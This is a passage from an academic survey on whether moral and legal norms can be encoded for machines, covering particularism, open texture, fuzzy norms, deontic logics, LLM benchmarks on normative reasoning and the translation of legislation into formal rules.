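Ranking d3 above d1 would give the same verdict without d2, but d1 would remain as an outweighed reason. If a further rule set d3 aside, perhaps because the police already had a copy of the data, the robot would erase the data in response to a coerced request.

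Dancy could object that d3 treats the request and the threat together as the reason, whereas he would call the request the reason and the threat a background condition. Some generalists, including Brad Hooker, prefer to combine the two into one larger reason. For a machine, the choice hardly matters as long as both approaches give the same verdicts. It matters more if the combinations grow, because a rule with fifteen conditions may never apply to more than one case.

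McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant. On their reading, the fact that an act would make somebody happy is a reason to do it only if both the happiness and the way of obtaining it are consistent with the categorical imperative, so one exceptionless principle determines when happiness counts as a reason. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good were the same as being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

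Horty's reply shows that a reason's significance can vary according to rules, but not that anybody can write a complete list of those rules. For example, if the patient makes the request while delirious, d1 still applies because nobody wrote a default about delirium.

### Is there a pattern for the rules to capture?

McKeever and Ridge argue that a complete list of morally relevant considerations must exist, even if nobody has written it. They reason that people with practical wisdom can judge a full range of new cases reliably, and could not do so unless a finite number of considerations served as reasons and a finite number of other factors strengthened or cancelled those reasons in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objects that this assumes too much practical wisdom, and that a more modest kind does not require exceptionless principles. His objection seems right, since even thoughtful people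 often do not know how to judge unfamiliar cases. The argument still supports the more limited conclusion that where people do judge reliably, there is probably some regularity that they have learned.

Particularists also have trouble explaining why some features matter more than others. If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, a patient's pain seems no more important morally than the colour of the curtains. Some particularists answer that pain is a default reason, which counts unless something prevents it, while the colour counts only if something gives it significance. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge argue that almost every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to help. In *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004), Vayrynen argues that default reasons based on what is normal do not support particularism over other views.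 Particularists who accept default reasons also accept something that a programmer can encode.

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) criticises the particularist claim that there is no finite way to state how reasons combine into a verdict. He argues that without one, it is unclear what "counting in favour" of an act means.

Richard Holton takes an intermediate position. He thinks that a principle explains every moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. This looks very much like a defeasible rule, but a prover checks only its own list for stronger rules, while Holton's clause requires that no stronger principle exist at all. A robot that erases the voice recording has correctly established that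 no listed rule forbids it, but an unlisted principle still might.

Hooker defends principles on the practical grounds that people need to be able to rely on one another, and that somebody who accepts known principles is easier to predict. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* presents the dispute through Gerry, who accepts a set of principles, and Patty, who judges case by case. Dancy replies that Patty is predictable too if she assesses the reasons reliably, just as we can expect people to act sensibly without first agreeing on principles of rationality. That is plausible for people, because we have long experience with them. A new robot has no such record and may make mistakes no person would make, so Hooker's argument is stronger for machines. But Hooker accepts that deciding whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and judgement, which an engineer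 cannot assume a robot has.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Awad and colleagues studied how people make exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant considered one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The scenarios gave different reasons for cutting in, such as a dropped soup spoon, an urgent need to vomit or a flight leaving in 20 minutes.

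Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off various people would be, including the person cutting in, those at different points in the line, and people generally if everyone in that situation cut in. Half gave the ratings first and half gave the verdicts first, but the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

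The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. This does not fit the rule "never cut in", or the rule that one may cut in only to get something other than what the line is for. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable influence on the verdicts.

Awad and colleagues take the variation as a first hint that people are not using a simple rule. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so the degrees of approval show how the group divided. If 60% approve of a scenario, they may be following one simple rule and the other 40% another. The results therefore exclude only a single simple rule that everybody shares, which is less than McDowell's argument requires. Verdicts about the airport also differed significantly from those about the deli and the bathroom,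 but the reasons for cutting in differed too and may explain the difference.

The study suggests that instead of listing exceptions, a designer could give the machine the test that people seem to apply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone in this situation did the same. Awad and colleagues propose a graph called a SEP-net, in which the verdict can depend directly on the scenario, like a quick rule, or on estimates of the consequences. The version built from their data covers only the 25 reasons in the study. To judge any other reason, the machine would have to estimate the consequences itself.

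This replaces a problem of drafting with one of prediction. It also leaves open how to describe "this situation", which is the same difficulty Olson's logic has with maxims. Imagining that everyone does the same may give different answers for "relatives want a recording" and "a daughter wants the last recording of her mother's voice". The study is about what people think is acceptable, as its authors stress, so a machine that reproduced people's answers perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they share.

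### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied it to law. Their point gives an argument about the words in a norm:

1. To apply a norm, one must decide whether its terms fit the case.
2. No definition of a term such as "harm" or "vehicle" settles every case that could arise.
3. So no code written in such terms settles every case in advance.

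Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague term already has borderline cases, and a more exact definition can reduce their number. A term with open texture may be clear in every known case but unclear in one that nobody imagined, such as an animal that is just like a cat but grows to a gigantic size.

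It may be unclear, for example, whether the care robot has "erased" the data if it deletes the file but a backup remains, or if it encrypts the file and destroys the key. Deontic logic assumes that the statement "the robot has erased the data" is true or false at each world, but does not provide a way to decide which. The difficulty arises before any inference begins, so changing the logic cannot remove it.

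The argument is sound, but human institutions work with such terms all the time. Hart thought that rules settle the central cases and leave officials to use discretion in the rest. A robot could similarly refer unclear cases to a person, provided its classifier can recognise them as unclear instead of sorting every object into "vehicle" or "not a vehicle".

### Fuzzy norms

Another response is to let a norm's terms apply by degrees. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, do this with fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Their example is a healthcare robot that a user has told to open the curtains. The robot opens them if the user is dressed, but if she is undressed, it leaves them closed unless she is highly distressed.

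The user decides how much each kind of garment contributes to being dressed and sets a threshold, here 0.8. A top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, sleepwear for 0.8 and a dress for 1. Somebody in a top and trousers scores 0.9 and so counts as dressed. Somebody wearing only one sock and a hat falls below the threshold.

For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature:

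1. It determines how well each reading fits labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". A reading can partly fit two labels.
2. Each rule assigns a level of distress to a combination of labels. The rule's weight is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds.
3. The robot takes the weighted average of the rules' conclusions, with low distress as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.
4. If the user is undressed, it opens the curtains only if the average is above 0.6.

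In the worked case the average is 0.635, which Assadi and Inverardi interpret as high distress, so the robot opens the curtains. But if only rules for medium and high distress apply, an average of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55% of the weight (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8). With a cut-off of 0.65, halfway between the two levels, the robot would leave the curtains closed. The logic does not determine which cut-off is right, and the paper reports no test with users.

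Such numbers also make mistakes easy to miss. The dressing algorithm adds each distinct score only once, so that extra socks make no difference. If a user gave tops and trousers the same score of 0.5, the algorithm would count it once and classify somebody wearing both as undressed, although the accompanying formula would count both.

The method represents vagueness better than a yes or no does, and it lets users define "dressed" for themselves. But the action is not graded, because the robot still either opens the curtains or does not. The method also does not resolve the conflict between privacy and distress, although Assadi and Inverardi suggest it can. The order of the IF and ELSE clauses had already put high distress above privacy, and the fuzzy score only determines when that priority takes effect. Open texture also remains, since a frightened user may have normal readings and somebody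 who has just exercised may have a high heart rate without being distressed.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One rests on the claim that no code can replace moral judgement. The other would apply even to a perfect code:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions ought to make them for the right reasons.
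2. To act for a reason, an agent must take something to be a reason, which requires an attitude such as belief.
3. A machine that follows a code has no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine make these decisions, even if it decides exactly as a good person would.

They support the first premise with the case of a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army with a policy of recruiting such soldiers, even if their conduct was faultless.

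Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than human soldiers. Their third premise concerned systems that could do only one narrow task and could not hold a conversation. Applying it to more general systems requires a further argument about what it takes to have a belief.

One reply is that the reasons belong to the people who wrote the code. If a robot keeps data because lawyers ranked preserving evidence above erasing data, the lawyers had a reason even if the robot did not. This reply works best when the code settles the case in advance, leaving the machine little to choose, and is weak when the machine must extend the code to a case its writers never considered. The objection is therefore more serious the less complete the code is, but it gives no reason to think that norms cannot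 be put into formulas.

### Complete, good enough, and known to be good enough

Sceptical arguments about codes often run together three claims:

- No finite code gives the right verdict in every possible case.
- No code is good enough for a bounded task.
- Nobody can know that a code is good enough.

McDowell's argument and the argument from open texture support the claim about completeness, which Holton accepts even though he believes in principles. That claim is probably true of moral norms that people could write down, but it does not follow that every code fails at every task. A hospital can restrict which data the robot handles and require a nurse's approval before any erasure. The robot's code might be wrong about the voice recording and still lead to fewer mistakes than the practice it replaced. Whether it is good enough depends on how often such cases occur, how much harm a mistake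 does and who would otherwise decide. None of the philosophical arguments addresses these questions. The claim that a code will fail is more plausible for a weapon on a battlefield, where the possible situations are much harder to limit.

The claim about knowledge is partly statistical. If the robot's verdict is right in all of 3,000 randomly drawn cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it errs in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind. This assumes that competent judges agree on the right verdicts and that future cases come from the same population. Holism about reasons threatens the second assumption, because a change that nobody thought relevant, such as a new kind of patient on the ward, might change the moral significance of a request or a refusal.

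The same difficulty affects human staff and trained networks. With a written code, an auditor can at least see which features the verdicts depend on and ask whether a change on the ward affects any of them. Engineers can also record the conditions in which they tested the code and have the robot refer its decisions to a person when those conditions change. This protects patients only from changes that the robot can detect or that somebody reports.

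## Which inferences about obligation should a machine accept?

A hospital that has limited what its robot does and written suitable norms for it must still decide which conclusions the robot may draw from them. The main logics give different answers:

| Test | SDL | Dyadic preference logic | Input/output logic | Defeasible deontic logic | Horty's STIT logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure under consequence | yes | yes, under the same condition | yes, for the output | no, each conclusion needs a rule | yes |
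| Chisholm set | inconsistent or redundant | consistent and independent | consistent output, with the constraint | consistent | as in SDL, if all the duties concern one moment |
| Factual detachment | only for A → OB | no | yes, unless the constraint removes the norm | yes, unless another rule blocks it | as in SDL |
| Conflicting duties | contradiction | impossible, or everything is obligatory | several consistent sets of norms, with the constraint | no verdict without a priority | impossible for a single agent |
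| Explicit agent | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cost of computation | decidable | decidable (system E) | entailment tests, plus a search for the largest consistent sets | linear time without quantifiers | practical on small finite models; a general model finder failed on a version with time |

### Real and apparent disagreements

Some of these differences arise because the logics serve different purposes. SDL describes an agent's obligations once someone has settled every conflict between norms. Input/output logic and defeasible deontic logic start from norms that may still clash, so a designer could use either to settle the conflicts and then reason about the result in SDL. STIT logic is used to determine which of an agent's actions are best, a judgment that the other four leave to whoever writes the norms.

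The entries in the bottom row describe different tasks, so they do not rank the logics. Decidability, for example, puts no limit on how long an answer takes. In input/output logic, each new pair of conflicting norms can double the number of largest consistent sets, so ten unrelated conflicts can produce 1,024 of them. Defeasible deontic logic is faster partly because it can express less, with no "and" or "or" inside an obligation.

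The disagreement about factual detachment affects what the care robot must do. After unlawful processing, its unconditional duty is to erase the data in defeasible deontic logic, but to keep them in system E. Engesser and Ciabattoni criticize the preference-based logics for supporting factual detachment only weakly. They think input/output logic does better here, but object that it cannot express norms about norms, such as "if drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden too".

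Part of the disagreement over closure is about what "obligatory" means. If "B is obligatory" means that the robot cannot comply unless B is true, closure is correct, because a robot that must post a letter cannot do so without making "the letter is posted or burned" true. If it means that bringing about B counts as doing one's duty, closure is wrong. A machine needs the first meaning to rule out plans and the second to count violations.

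### What people accept

Logicians found these paradoxes by noticing that a system derives sentences that sound false, such as "you ought to post the letter or burn it". The paradoxes therefore depend on intuitions about sentences rather than on observed machine failures, and experiments can test how widely people share those intuitions.

The best-known experiments on reasoning about norms use the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see one side of each of four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. The right choice is the odd number and the lowercase letter, since only these cards could reveal a counterexample. According to the summary in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues,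 2026), fewer than 10% of participants choose this pair, but people do better when the rule is a norm. For example, when the rule is "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", they are more likely to pick the right cards, "blood" and "no gloves".

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak reported this advantage in 1985 and attributed it to schemas people use to reason about situations such as needing permission. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that natural selection had shaped a specialised ability to reason about social exchange.

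However, the two versions of the task set different problems. Participants who see the numbers and letters have to find out whether the rule is true, while those who read about the nurse can take the rule for granted and look for somebody breaking it, which may be easier. Neither version tests whether people infer one obligation from another, so these results are not direct evidence about Ross's paradox or free choice.

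Abe and colleagues gave 160 such problems to nine language models. All nine did better on norms than on other rules, by 5 to 41 percentage points. But some of the right answers may come from simply choosing cards that the rule mentions. When both halves of a norm were affirmative, as in the nurse's rule, the model gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could show a violation ("no gloves") in 55% of cases. When the second half was negative, as in "must not wear gloves", the rule mentioned the card that could show a violation ("gloves"), and the model chose it in 95% of cases. People also tend to pick the cards a rule mentions.

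Experiments on conversation bear more directly on Ross's paradox. Defenders of SDL say that "you ought to post the letter or burn it" is misleading but true, like "some elephants are mammals". *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which adults took longer to reject the elephant sentence than to accept it, and rejected it less often under time pressure, although other researchers contest these findings. If Ross's conclusion sounds wrong for the same reason, people in a hurry should object to it less. Finding that they object just as much would be some evidence against this defence of SDL.

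### What language models accept

Designers now use language models to read norms for other systems, so it matters which inferences the models draw. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 640 problems. Each problem has one premise and one possible conclusion, and follows one of 11 patterns. Some sentences fit common sense, some contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and some contain invented words.

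The expected answers agree with SDL on eight patterns and follow ordinary intuition instead on the other three. "You may travel to Japan or France" is supposed to imply "you may travel to Japan", but that inference is invalid in SDL. "You must tell the truth" is not supposed to imply "you must tell the truth or lie", and "you may learn to sing" is not supposed to imply "you may learn to sing or dance", although both inferences are valid in SDL. A flawless theorem prover for SDL would therefore get 160 of the 640 problems wrong and score 75%.

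GPT-4o did best, with 84.22% when the prompt contained no examples and 97.03% when it contained an answered example of each pattern. Its results on three patterns explain much of the difference:

| Step | Expected answer | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is obligatory", so "A is permitted" | follows | 56.67% | 81.67% |
| "A is not permitted", so "A is not obligatory" | follows | 100% | 100% |
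| "A is obligatory", so "A or B is obligatory" | does not follow | 40% | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is not very impressive, because the prompt illustrated this pattern with Ross's own letter example and stated that the conclusion does not follow. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement comes from superficial pattern matching.

The first two steps are logically equivalent, so it is inconsistent to accept the second and reject the first. Ozeki and colleagues trace some of the errors to one way of expressing permission. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "you must take care of your health" to "you can choose to take care of your health" because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that the matter is optional. That reading seems reasonable. "You may" can also suggest "you need not", but "you may not" is a prohibition and loses that suggestion. A person who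 understood the words might therefore give the same two answers as GPT-4o. However, "can choose to" is only one of five expressions for permission in the benchmark, so it may not explain all the errors.

The models also tended to accept both free choice and the step from "you may do A" to "you may do A or B". Together, these inferences lead from permission to read a patient's record to permission to publish it. The benchmark tests each inference separately, so it does not show whether a model would combine them.

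GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on the subject matter. Without examples, it was right on 94% of problems that fit common sense and 77% of those that contradict it, excluding Ross's pattern, which has no common-sense version. This is a concern for a machine that has to follow unusual regulations, since the validity of an inference does not depend on whether the norm is familiar.

Obligation itself seems to be less of a problem than the overall scores suggest. Ozeki and colleagues also tested reasoning about what is certain or possible, and GPT-4o scored 93.75% without examples. Its score on norms was more than nine points lower, mostly because of the three disputed patterns, which have no counterpart in the other set. On the eight patterns that the two sets share, it scored about 91% on norms.

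### Does more reasoning help?

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, the same group tested seven open-weight models on 200 problems in October 2026. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model gave the expected everyday answer to Ross's inference in fewer than half of cases. The models did better on free choice. When prompted to judge by everyday standards, they shifted only partly toward everyday answers, and two of the reasoning models still showed almost no preference for them over formal ones. Instructions to follow formal logic worked better.

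The researchers assigned one everyday answer to each pattern, and experts in logic chose the examples, so a low score does not prove that a model differs from ordinary speakers. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, before the study.

Kou and colleagues, who included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4, varied only how long a model thinks. With more thinking, 30 of 40 open models became more literal about "some", "or" or both. For "or", this means they were less likely to take "A or B" to mean "not both". GPT-5 also became more literal. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some", and whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more or less literal depended on the answer format. Results for modal words varied by model.

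These experiments reveal a problem for any system that lets a language model interpret norms, although they do not test Ross's inference or free choice. Suppose a rule says that the robot may send a record to the doctor or the insurer. The same model might conclude that the robot may not send the record to both, but reach the opposite conclusion when it reasons for longer. A designer who wants a stable interpretation should settle it once and store the result instead of querying the model each time the robot acts.

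### How much does the word "must" matter?

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no real obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. Park and colleagues call this a bias, because advice to carry an umbrella does not create a moral or legal duty.

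However, the question was whether the sentence is deontic, and "you must carry an umbrella" arguably is, even if nobody has such a duty. What a sentence means has long been distinguished from whether a norm is in force. Park and colleagues also asked the stricter question of whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases. GPT-4o then answered "no" to nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must", though several smaller models answered "yes" more often when the word was present.

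People react to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the average ratings were:

| Sentences | People, without "must" or similar | People, with it | GPT-4o, without it | GPT-4o, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

GPT-4o's low rating for duties stated without "must" may be the more serious failure. A machine that recognises duties only when someone uses a word like "must" will miss many of them, because people often express duties by describing a role, such as being the father of two children.

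The effect does not seem to carry over to all reasoning about duties. Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which someone cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked the models whether that person must still comply. Adding "must" to the obligation made little difference and did not consistently increase "yes" answers. In a separate test, four labelled examples reduced the original bias, cutting the share of everyday sentences that GPT-4o called deontic from 62% to 6%.

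### Applying real rules

Applying real regulations takes more than single inferences. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on United States tax, housing and immigration law and on airline baggage rules. On the hardest tax calculations, the best result from models released in 2025 or earlier was 44.4%. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the statute and run calculations instead of reading the whole statute in the prompt. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on these problems, while the weaker Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. The exact figures are uncertain because the hard set contains only 35 tax calculations and the researchers counted any trial that took more than ten minutes as wrong.

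GPT-5.2's improvement suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right provision and calculating correctly, and neither SDL nor its rivals would help with that. A designer who worries only about deontic paradoxes may therefore overlook more common sources of error.

### From usage to action

Evidence of this kind can show how people and models use words such as "must", "may" and "or". That matters when a robot has to work out what a nurse meant. It cannot show which inferences are safe to act on, because this depends on what the robot does with the conclusion and on what a mistake would cost:

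| Inference | Possible harm if the robot wrongly accepts it | Possible harm if the robot wrongly rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| From "obligatory" to "permitted" | It carries out one norm and ignores another that forbids the act. | It waits for permission that it already has. |
| From "A is obligatory" to "A or B is obligatory" | A second program does B and leaves A undone. | Little, because the original duty remains. |
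| From "A or B is permitted" to "B is permitted" | It does something that nobody meant to allow. | It asks an unnecessary question. |

A designer deciding which inferences a robot should accept has to consider the task as well as the inference. Even if everybody accepted free choice, a robot should usually confirm an ambiguous permission before doing something irreversible. In an emergency, though, waiting for permission may do more harm than a mistake would. Ross's inference would be harmless for ruling out plans even if everybody rejected it. A robot can reasonably infer "permitted" from "obligatory" once it has looked for conflicting norms.

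Further tests would help with these decisions. Researchers could give the 640 problems to ordinary speakers to see whether they give the expected answers. They could also test how machines act, in addition to how they answer. For example, they could give an agent a duty to post a letter in a simulated office where the postbox is locked and a fire is burning in the grate, then check whether a list of the original norms stops the agent from burning the letter. A similar test could give an agent permission to read a file and check whether, over a series of steps, it comes to treat publishing the file as permitted too.

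## Can written norms be translated into formulas faithfully?

All the inferences compared so far start from formulas, but a regulation is written as text. If the translation is wrong, even a flawless theorem prover will draw wrong conclusions. Australia's "robodebt" scheme had this kind of translation problem. It automatically compared government data to claim back welfare payments, and legal errors in its code led to hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. As Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) recount in *Encoding legislation*, the government reached a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

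### One clause, step by step

The Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code limits when a phone company may close a customer's complaint. The company needs the consent of the consumer or former customer, or else it must have complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e) of the code. Someone who translates this clause into defeasible deontic logic, usually called a coder, has five things to do:

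1. Split the text. The clause contains a ban on closing complaints and four exceptions to the ban.
2. Choose the atoms, which are the basic propositions that the rules treat as units. Here they could be "complaint", "close" and "consent", with c, d and e for compliance with the other three clauses.
3. Choose the modality. The ban is an obligation not to close the complaint, and the exceptions are permissions.
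4. Write the conditions of each rule.
5. Give the exceptions priority over the ban.

The result is a small set of rules:

- t1: complaint ⇒ O¬close
- t2: complaint, consent ⇒ P close
- t3: complaint, c ⇒ P close
- t4: complaint, d ⇒ P close
- t5: complaint, e ⇒ P close
- t2, t3, t4 and t5 each have priority over t1.

The default prohibition, t1, is easy to forget because the clause expresses it only through the word "only". A coder who summarises the clause as "the company may close a complaint if the customer consents" will write t2 and leave out t1, with this effect:

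| Facts about the complaint | With t1 | Without t1 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer consents. | The company may close it. | The company may close it. |
| No exception applies. | The company must not close it. | Nothing forbids closing it. |

Without t1, software that treats whatever is not forbidden as permitted would let the company close any complaint. A tester who tried only the four exceptions would miss the error, because both versions give the same answers in those cases. Leaving out the priorities does less damage. If the customer consents, t1 and t2 block each other, and the software establishes neither a ban nor an explicit permission.

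The atom c causes a different problem. Suppose clause (c) imposes duties only in certain situations, and none of them arose. The company has not violated (c), but it is unclear whether it has "complied with" (c). If it has, it can close the complaint without consent simply because (c) did not apply. The coder has to decide whether this counts as compliance, and the finished formula t3 will not show that the coder made this decision.

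### How far human coders agree

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, measured how long it takes to translate law into formulas. Fourteen people translated seven Italian legal texts into defeasible deontic logic, at an average of four seconds per character. That is about two hours for a 1,800-character page, which fits an informal estimate of four to five pages a day for experienced coders. At this rate, one person would need about 60 working days to translate the Italian Criminal Code, which has 435,939 characters. Describing the test cases in the same notation took about as long per character as translating the law.

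Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable because only about 6% of the test cases came out wrong. This figure is probably too low. The organisers had chosen the 14 participants from about 30 candidates for doing well on trial tasks, and the participants corrected their translations together before the test. The same group wrote both the rules and the formal descriptions of the cases, and Cristani and colleagues accept that the error rate would rise if different people did each job.

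Whether two coders produce the same rules is a separate question. Witt and colleagues tested this with three legally trained research assistants. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as use for research or parody. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms, and then each worked alone on three other sections of the Copyright Act. The measure of agreement was the number of items two coders shared, divided by the average number they had written:

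| | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 17% (11% to 29%) | 39% (27% to 53%) |

The figures are averages over the three pairs, with the range for cleaned rules in brackets. Cleaning meant standardising names (for example, by removing "the" and putting verbs in the present tense) and repairing rules that the software could not run.

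This experiment does not support the claim by Horner and colleagues, who cite it, that coders working alone agreed on about 3% of rules by meaning. The original study's only 3% figure is for one pair of coders in the second week, before cleaning. The cleaned average for the first week is 17%, and even the cleaned figures mostly concern names and format rather than meaning.

The shared list probably raised agreement, although the coders translated different sections each week and the second set may have been easier. Three coders are too few to infer much about coders in general from any of the percentages.

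Some of the disagreement is harmless. One coder wrote a single atom for "the purpose of research or study" where another wrote eight finer ones. "If A or B, then C" can be one rule or two, with the same consequences. But some differences that look like matters of style are not. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of certain works, and excludes computer programs. The first coder wrote one rule with the condition "not a computer program". The second wrote a general rule and an exception with priority over it. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound and find the first more straightforward. In defeasible deontic logic, however, a negative premise has to be established like any other, so the two versions can give different answers (leaving the other conditions aside):

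| What the software knows | One rule with a negative condition | General rule with an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The work is not a computer program. | The right exists. | The right exists. |
| The work is a computer program. | No conclusion. | The right does not exist. |
| Neither. | No conclusion. | The right exists. |

The last row matters most for a machine, which will often have incomplete files.

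### What language models get right

Horner and colleagues gave language models the part of the telecommunications code that contains the clause about closing complaints. It consists of 22 short passages, for which an earlier project had produced a reference encoding by hand. By their count, the reference contains 69 atoms and 52 rules. They tried four models (GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) and several methods:

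- One passage at a time, with a prompt that contained instructions and worked examples.
- All the passages in one prompt.
- Fine-tuning, which here meant training GPT-4o further on 44 other passages and their reference encodings.
- Two stages, in which one model chose the atoms and a second model, or the same one again, wrote the rules.

Precision is the share of a model's rules that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference rules that the model found. F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. These are some of the results:

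| Method | Atoms | Rules with the right conclusion | Rules with the right conclusion and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini, all passages at once | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 for atoms, GPT-4o for rules | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The fine-tuned model in the table had gone through its 44 training passages once. Further rounds made it worse, which is unsurprising with so few passages.

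In every experiment, the models correctly labelled every atom as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They succeeded partly because many of the code's clauses come under the heading that a supplier "must take the following actions". The Italian article on homicide is harder to translate because it contains no "must" and says only that whoever causes a death is punished with at least 21 years in prison. One of Cristani and colleagues' coders translated it as ⇒ O(¬death ⊗ basic_punishment), a duty that no death occurs, with the punishment as compensation if one does. The coder added the duty, and the atom "death" omits who caused it.

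Most of the models' errors were in the atoms and conditions. The fine-tuned model wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched the reference. Five had the right conclusion under the wrong conditions, and four matched no reference rule. Eleven of the 52 reference rules had no counterpart in the model's output.

This pattern arises because a modality is a choice among three options, usually indicated by a word in the sentence, while an atom requires the coder to decide where one proposition ends and the next begins. The coder then has to use the same atom wherever that proposition recurs. The reference used "resolvable15Days" throughout, but the models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one place and "cannotResolveIn15Days" in another. A theorem prover treats these as unrelated propositions, so one will never trigger a rule that depends on the other.

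For the clause about closing complaints, the models created an atom for "clause (c) has been complied with", but their translation of clause (c) included no rule that leads to it. So a permission like t3 can never take effect, and a company that had done everything (c) requires would still be forbidden to close the complaint.

Giving the models a list of the atoms they had already used did not help. The models reused more atoms, but often in the wrong places. In the two-stage method, the results depended little on which model wrote the rules, so Horner and colleagues conclude that the choice of atoms is the main source of error. They left priorities between rules out of the experiment because the passages contain few of them. The experiment therefore did not test the fifth step of the procedure, which ethical governors with conflicting norms need most.

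Other researchers have translated statutes into ordinary program code instead of deontic logic. One system used language models to turn the data-breach notification laws of 13 American states into Python, and the code passed about 89% of its test cases. Unlike matching a reference translation, passing a test doesn't depend on the names chosen in the code.

### Faithful to what?

The fine-tuned model's F1 of 0.74 and the copyright coders' agreement score of 0.39 do not show that the model is more reliable than lawyers. Both scores use the same formula, which divides the number of shared rules by the average number of rules in the two sets. But the texts were different, and Horner and colleagues matched rules by meaning, whereas Witt and colleagues compared strings of characters. The model had also trained on 44 passages from the same reference encoding and could pick up its style, while the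 copyright coders had only a shared list of atoms.

The reference encoding is only one interpretation of the text, and it is incomplete. One clause requires the company to explain how it sets priorities if a consumer is dissatisfied with the timeframes for a complaint or wants it treated as urgent. The reference has rules only for the first case, and some models lost points for including both. The size of the reference is also uncertain, since the earlier project counted 65 atoms and 36 rules in the same sections. A score of 0.74 therefore includes some cases in which a correct answer was marked wrong because of an error in the reference, and the published figures do not show how many.

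A formalisation of a law could be faithful by following the text clause by clause. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe this literal approach as the historical norm and report that recent research questions its value. One practical advantage is that engineers know which rules to change when a legislature amends a clause. But the literal meaning of a provision is not always its legal meaning, because Australian courts also consider a statute's context and purpose and may depart from the grammatical reading.

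The alternative is to require the formulas to give the verdicts that a court would give. Horner and colleagues point out that only the judiciary can provide an authentic interpretation, and only for provisions that have been disputed in court. The coder has to predict how a court would interpret the rest. For a similar reason, Witt and colleagues decline to say how well their participants' rules matched the Copyright Act.

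An engineer can make the question manageable by first writing down the interpretation in plain language and having somebody with authority approve it. For the complaint clause, the interpretation would include a sentence on what counts as complying with (c). Lawyers can then argue about whether the interpretation is right, while engineers test whether the formulas express it.

### Three kinds of test

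Each of the three common tests misses something. Matching against a reference penalises harmless differences and inherits the reference's mistakes.

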